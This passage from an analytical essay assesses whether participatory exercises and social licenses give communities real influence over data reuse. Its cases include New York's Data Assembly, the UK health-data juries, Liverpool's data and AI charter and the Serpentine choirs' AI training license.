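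If the community finds that its data have contributed to unacceptable bias or harm, it can also require the organization to retrain the model, remove biased outputs or stop certain uses. Stopping a use is often the most realistic option, because nobody has to trace the data's influence inside the model. Another clause keeps the community's terms in force for its portion of any larger dataset. This could help if a second developer wanted to train on that dataset, but it would do little about models that already exist.

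The community therefore has most of its power before training begins. Verhulst and colleagues also argue for acting early, while people can still influence how developers build a system. One condition worth demanding at that stage is that the developer keep the interviews in a database that the chatbot searches whenever an analyst asks a question, rather than train the chatbot on them. Deleting interviews from the database would stop the chatbot from looking them up again, but deleting them after training would not undo the training. The questionnaire asks whether third parties may create derivatives such as AI models, but the facilitator would have to raise this design choice separately.

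Keeping data outside the model creates risks of its own. In *The Context Loop*, Verhulst and Singh discuss AI systems that remember each user's preferences, behavior and past interactions. They warn that one memory may combine information from separate parts of a person's life, and that a system that constantly draws on it can influence how people understand themselves and make decisions. In their view, digital self-determination includes people having a say in how data shape them.

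The three-phase process does not suit an assistant's memory well. That memory is about one person and can change with every conversation, so there is no obvious community to invite to a workshop and no fixed dataset to describe in a contract. Letting each person control what the assistant remembers seems a more natural starting point, even though consent has the weaknesses that led the GovLab to look beyond it.

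### The 2026 guide and the option of stopping

The GovLab returned to the first phase with its next tool, a facilitator's guide by Verhulst and Adam Zable, one of his co-authors on the 2025 report. The IDSD Network's blog, *Empowering Our Digital Journey*, lists it under 10 March 2026. The guide has a worksheet on the same six questions and advice for people who run workshops, focus groups or assemblies. According to the IDSD Network, it also helps them record disagreement, uncertainty and limits that participants will not negotiate. The discussion may show that reuse should pause or not go ahead.

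Recording disagreement would have improved the settlement workshop. The note-taker looked for issues that came up repeatedly, but a danger that threatens only one family might come up just once. The Data Assembly had much the same difficulty with political activists and religious minorities.

The guide's more important addition is the option of stopping the reuse. All three scenarios in the 2025 report end with the organization adopting agreed terms. Verhulst and colleagues did say in that report that a social license might be the wrong way to govern data if communities with competing claims to it could not agree. An organization could take that as a reason to skip the license and use the data anyway. The guide makes that conclusion harder to draw because it treats stopping the reuse as a possible result of asking people.

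Someone still has to act on that result, often the organization that wanted the data and paid for the workshop. Before the first meeting, a community would be wise to get that organization's written promise not to go ahead without the community's agreement.

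## Have such exercises given the public influence over data reuse?

An organization's promise to stop is worth having only if organizations sometimes change their plans because of what people tell them. According to the GovLab, officials in New York did. In a 2025 report, Verhulst and colleagues list the Data Assembly first among initiatives they say have successfully aligned data practices with community values. They write that participants' input was "helping to shape local policies", but don't name a policy.

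### Agreement and influence in New York

Good evidence of influence would be a decision the city would not have made without participants' input, such as turning down a dataset or making a rule about location data from protests. An official's agreement is much weaker evidence, because officials can agree with recommendations that describe what they already do.

A city official said that the Data Assembly's principles matched those of the Recovery Data Partnership, an existing arrangement through which companies and civic organizations gave data to city analysts for the pandemic response. If so, the assembly gave the city no reason to change anything. The New York Public Library co-hosted the discussions, but its representative did not endorse the framework.

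Verhulst was one of the partnership's advisers, so ideas could still have reached it through him. He mentioned the role in *Re-use of smart city data*, his written testimony to the City Council's technology committee from around the start of 2021. He also encouraged the city to explore "assembling mini-publics of its own" or to commission others to run them, which suggests that the city had not yet adopted the method.

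The GovLab's *Highlights from Panel on Civic Trust for NYC Open Data Week* (2023) describes a discussion two years later in which he cited the Data Assembly and again asked whether New York could better institutionalize its use of data. Betsy MacLean, the city's first chief engagement officer, said on the same panel that the worst thing an official can do is ask for someone's opinion "and then not do anything about it".

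It is unclear whether the promised assemblies in other American cities took place. The 2025 list of examples includes none of them, though it would have been an obvious place to mention one. It is also unclear whether the planned data literacy training took place. In *Participatory Approaches to Responsible Data Reuse and Establishing a Social License*, a book chapter that uses the Data Assembly as a case study, Verhulst, Zahuranec and Zable still present investment in data literacy as a need.

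The 2025 claim about local policies therefore lacks support. Officials heard participants' views, which may have influenced them in ways nobody recorded, but that is a much weaker claim.

### Later projects by the GovLab and The Data Tank

The Data Tank, Verhulst's other organization, worked with AFD on a study of Colombia, Senegal and Nepal. *Responsible Data Re-use in Developing Countries* (Verhulst, Sandor and colleagues, 2024) describes projects that other organizations had run. The researchers looked for cases with effective and innovative public engagement, so the three cases can show how engagement works when it goes well, but not how often it goes well.

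In Colombia, the International Center for Tropical Agriculture (CIAT) wanted to combine government weather data with farmers' associations' harvest records to forecast growing conditions. The associations were reluctant to open databases they had built over more than 15 years. They shared some of the data at first, and the collaboration sped up after CIAT showed them what it could do with it. Scientists and association members then interpreted the forecasts together at round tables over three or four months. CIAT had planned separate versions of its platform for farmers and technicians, but after testing them with both groups, it built a single hybrid instead. Farmers' decisions saved about $3.6 million in the following year.

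In Senegal, the national weather agency and an international research program combined census information about farmers with weather records to build a warning system, starting in the Kaffrine region in 2011. Many farmers were wary of scientific forecasts. They explained in workshops how they made decisions, and the scientists adapted the project to their needs. By August 2015 it had reached an estimated 7.4 million people, with the help of 82 community radio stations.

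The project in Pokhara, Nepal, followed the 2015 earthquake. A local organization, Kathmandu Living Labs, trained about 600 people to make and use an open map for disaster response. Some people feared that anyone could add mistakes, so the organizers introduced quality checks.

In all three countries, people influenced the service that the organizers built with the data. A farmer may well care more about a useful forecast than about who holds a database, but influencing the forecast doesn't let farmers decide whether, or on what terms, others may reuse data about them. Verhulst and colleagues describe Senegalese farmers improving the warnings, but not setting conditions for the use of census data. The Colombian associations clearly had the power to set conditions, because they held the records and could have withheld them.

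In March 2023, The GovLab took part in a series of "Youth Solutions Labs" with UNICEF and the Lancet Commission on Adolescent Health and Wellbeing, which was set up by the medical journal *The Lancet*. The commission's *Perspectives on Data Re-Use* reports that six online workshops brought together 123 people aged 16 to 20 from around the world. Most were comfortable with reuse only if it aimed to solve public problems and the data no longer identified anyone. Participants disagreed about whether organizations should reuse data every day or only in a crisis. The organizers planned to reflect these views in the commission's next report, but they don't describe any decision that the workshops changed.

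NextGenData appears to belong to The Data Tank, since its lead author, Elena Murray, worked there on the 2024 study. In *Engaging Youth on Responsible Data Reuse*, Murray, Shaikh and Verhulst report more than 70 young people, 12 events and 1,000 hours of participation over a year in Moldova, Tanzania, India and Kyrgyzstan. That is about 14 hours per person, far more than the Data Assembly's 90-minute meetings. Murray, Shaikh and colleagues write in *Who Decides What and How Data is Re-Used?* that partners in each country ran youth assemblies for people aged 19 to 24. The main products were a method and a toolkit that others can use, which are weaker evidence of influence than a clinic or school changing its data practices as a result would have been.

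### The UK juries on pandemic data

Other organizations have come closer to giving the public influence. Between March and May 2021, three online citizens' juries in England considered health data systems that the government had introduced under emergency powers. Each jury started with 18 people and lasted eight days, and 53 of the 54 jurors finished. They heard from 11 expert witnesses, and a separate panel checked the process for bias.

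*Citizens' Juries on Health Data Sharing in a Pandemic* reports how the jurors voted. It is a summary by NIHR ARC Greater Manchester, the research group that commissioned the juries with two national health data bodies. Jurors strongly preferred OpenSAFELY, a secure platform for research on patient records. 77% were "very much in support" of the decision to introduce it, compared with 38% for the NHS COVID-19 Data Store, a larger collection of pandemic data. Most jurors supported keeping each system for as long as it was valuable, from 58% for the Data Store to 87% for OpenSAFELY.

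Ben Goldacre and Jessica Morley cited the juries extensively in their April 2022 review of health data for the government, as evidence that the public understands and supports secure research platforms. This was a real use of the findings in an important document. But Goldacre had helped to create OpenSAFELY, so the juries probably gave him a stronger argument for something he already wanted.

A less famous result is better evidence of influence. The board that advises on the Summary Care Record, a short version of a patient's GP record, used the findings to recommend changes to how the program communicated with and involved the public. These changes did not concern what officials did with the data. Only 6% of jurors wanted the minister or organization responsible for a system to decide its future, and most wanted an independent body of experts and lay people to review it. NIHR ARC Greater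 Manchester lists several results of the juries, but not the creation of such a body.

### Liverpool's charter

In March 2025, 59 residents of the Liverpool City Region spent four full days discussing what "trustworthy and beneficial" data and AI innovation would look like. The Civic Data Cooperative, a local data project, ran the assembly with money from the regional authority, according to its report *Liverpool City Region Residents' Assembly on Data and AI Innovation* (2025). The NHS, the authority and the University of Liverpool convened it.

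*Residents' Assembly on Data and AI Innovation Evaluation* (Beckett and Fryer-Smith, 2025) is a candid independent account of one such exercise. The organizers invited 21,000 households by post and drew participants at random from those who replied, balancing them by background and attitudes to AI. The residents produced about 80 principles. The chair grouped and reduced these to 22, participants ranked them, and further editing left a charter of 11. Of the 31 people who answered the final survey, only one was unhappy with the result, saying that nobody could enforce a charter without tangible targets.

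All three convening organizations signed letters of support, and the regional authority promised to build the charter's principles into its rules for managing information. At the launch in July 2025, a member of the authority's cabinet said it had already begun using the charter, according to Civic Data Cooperative's *Launching LCR Data and AI Charter*. But Beckett and Fryer-Smith could not say who would check compliance, and they saw early signs that some organizations might adopt only the parts they liked. Residents had discussed limiting data use to specified purposes, perhaps the most important condition for reuse, but this did not explicitly become a principle.

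It will also be hard to tell what the charter changed, because some of its principles may already be standard practice, as Civic Data Cooperative's *The Liverpool City Region Community Charter on Data and AI* (2025) acknowledges. New York had the same problem. The charter requires an independent review, at least every two years, of how partners use it (Civic Data Cooperative, 2025), so a proper test should come by July 2027. Someone will have to organize that review without the original team's program, which ended in early 2026, according to University of Liverpool's *Festival of Data brings three-day celebration of innovation and impact to Liverpool* (2026).

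### Fifteen choirs and a license

The clearest influence came from 15 British community choirs. The Serpentine, a London art institution, commissioned the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst to record the choirs and train AI models on their voices. Because the choirs knew about the AI from the start, the question of reuse concerned only what anyone else could do with the recordings.

Ding, Jäger and colleagues (2024), in *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice*, surveyed the singers and found that only 4% were uncomfortable with the artists making a model for the exhibition, but over 25% were uncomfortable with other people training one. A yes-or-no consent form would not have shown that difference. The team then asked singers to vote on statements about possible users and uses, and 37 people cast more than 700 votes. Some were comfortable with wide sharing, while others opposed commercial use.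 About 80% accepted non-commercial sharing if users credited the choirs and passed on the same terms.

Serpentine (2025) published license terms in January 2025 that closely follow that vote. Anyone who trains a model on the recordings must use it non-commercially, credit the source in public uses of the data and release any published model under similar terms. Users may not extract a soloist's voice. If they break the agreement, their license ends and they must delete every copy of the data.

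Of these exercises, this is the clearest case of people's stated conditions making it into a binding document. Verhulst and colleagues write that the singers "negotiated" the terms, but an intermediary run by Serpentine interpreted the votes and worked with lawyers to turn them into legal terms. The license lets Serpentine approve commercial uses and does not itself require it to ask the choirs. It also has no provision for deleting a model when the license ends.

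The choirs had an advantage that most people lack, because the recordings did not exist until they agreed to sing and performers have legal rights in recordings of their work. Like the Colombian farmers' associations, they had something the organizers could not easily get elsewhere. By contrast, the New Yorkers whose data went into a mobile operator's totals and the patients in a national database had already supplied their data.

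### Citizenwashing

Some critics think these exercises can do harm even when participants enjoy them and agree with the result. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) use "citizenwashing" to mean creating an illusion of public involvement while ruling out any serious use of what the public thinks. They observed every session of the European Commission's 2023 citizens' panel on virtual worlds, which had 150 participants, and the Belgian government's 2024 citizens' panel on AI, which had 60.

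Petit and Oleart argue that the organizers largely settled the outcome in advance. The Commission asked what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds", so participants had little room to ask whether anyone should develop them. An expert session included a Renault promotional video, with no critical view to balance it. Of the panel's 23 recommendations, one mentioned binding legislation and one mentioned penalties. In Belgium, the organizers thought participants had become too critical of AI and changed the experts for the final session.

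The outcomes alone prove little, since ordinary people may have liked the EU's policy, and Petit and Oleart accept that agreement with policy is not a problem in itself. Their interpretation also depends on their observations of the French-speaking groups in Belgium, the only groups they could follow. The change of experts is harder to dismiss, because an organizer who adjusts the evidence after hearing unwelcome opinions is no longer trying to find out what people think.

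The critique applies well to parts of the Liverpool assembly, although it was longer and more open to scrutiny. The assembly's question also assumed that innovation should go ahead. Some local organizations had feared that residents would demand a return to decisions made only by humans. Beckett and Fryer-Smith report that the speakers' positive attitudes on the first day prevented this, and they count that as a success. The organizers introduced more controversial uses of AI only on the third day, with little discussion. None of this shows bad faith, but it would have made it hard for a resident to argue for less AI.

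Verhulst and colleagues recognize that companies can use a social license as public relations. In mining, critics complained that companies consulted people just enough to avoid trouble. The GovLab replies that a license for data should contain enforceable conditions. That is right in principle, but its toolkit doesn't yet provide a way to enforce them. Until it does, a skeptic can reasonably ask whether participants could have said no, who chose the experts, and whether the organizer promised beforehand to respond. Petit and Oleart would keep deliberation but want it to include trade unions, campaign groups and open political conflict, which lottery-based panels tend to leave out.

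### Rules, representatives and cost

Another objection is that social licenses may take the place of binding rules. A government that has held a successful assembly may feel less need to pass a law, and a company can point to its workshops when someone proposes one. Verhulst and colleagues answer that a social license supplements the law rather than replacing it. Liverpool's charter similarly leaves legal responsibilities in place.

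But they also suggest that good engagement could help an organization show a "legitimate interest" in using data. European law allows organizations to process personal data without consent on that ground, unless people's own rights and interests outweigh it. A workshop with some members of a community could therefore help a company avoid asking the rest for consent. A regulator might reasonably count the workshop in the company's favor, but this is very close to substituting engagement for consent, which critics fear.

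There is no general answer to who speaks for the community. Petit and Oleart cite the philosopher Cristina Lafont, who argues that "empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many". People outside an assembly never chose its members and cannot vote them out. Other critics complain that a social license gives activists too much power to disrupt lawful projects. A choir can find legitimate representatives fairly easily because it has members and can hold a vote, though even there 37 voters spoke for hundreds of singers. Finding representatives is much harder for the people counted in a mobile operator's totals.

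Such exercises also take too much work to repeat for every dataset. The Liverpool project began in September 2024 and took ten months to hold four days of meetings and launch its charter, and its evaluators thought the team was too small for the work. Verhulst and colleagues accept that costs are high and warn that people stop taking part when they see no benefit. They hope standard contract clauses will make agreements cheaper.

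Liverpool wrote one charter for many projects, which spreads the cost but leaves the principles so general that an organization can interpret them loosely. The choirs' license is precise, but it covers only recordings like theirs. A sensible compromise might be to agree firm conditions for a class of uses, such as research on GP records, and call people back only when someone proposes a use outside it.

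### How could anyone tell that a social license has gone?

If a social license requires continued public acceptance, someone needs a way to tell when that acceptance ends. Beckett and Fryer-Smith suggest that the best measure of Liverpool's charter may be the absence of data and AI uses that worry the public. But they also found that few people knew how local public bodies were already using data, so a lack of objections could mean either that people accept these uses or that they don't know about them.

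A better measure would be an annual survey. An independent body could tell a random sample of the people affected how a dataset is being used, including by any new recipients, and ask whether each use is acceptable. It should recruit extra people from vulnerable groups and report their answers separately, so that the majority's approval doesn't hide those groups' objections.

The samples would have to be much larger than a typical assembly. If acceptance fell from 60% to 50%, the body would need about 385 people in each survey to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. With 55 people in each survey, the number in the Data Assembly, acceptance would have to fall by at least about 26 points for the body to have the same chance of detecting it.

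People's actions can also show whether they accept data reuse. Opt-outs, complaints and legal challenges may rise, or an intermediary may object, as English GPs did over the care.data programme. These signs can come late, but a sudden change in them should be explained.

Vanclay's objection to measuring a social license is a good reason not to treat 51% approval as permission, but a less convincing reason not to look for signs of trouble. The organization and the community could agree at the start which signs would suspend a use of the data until they had talked again. Otherwise the organization will be tempted to dismiss a bad result as not bad enough to justify a suspension.
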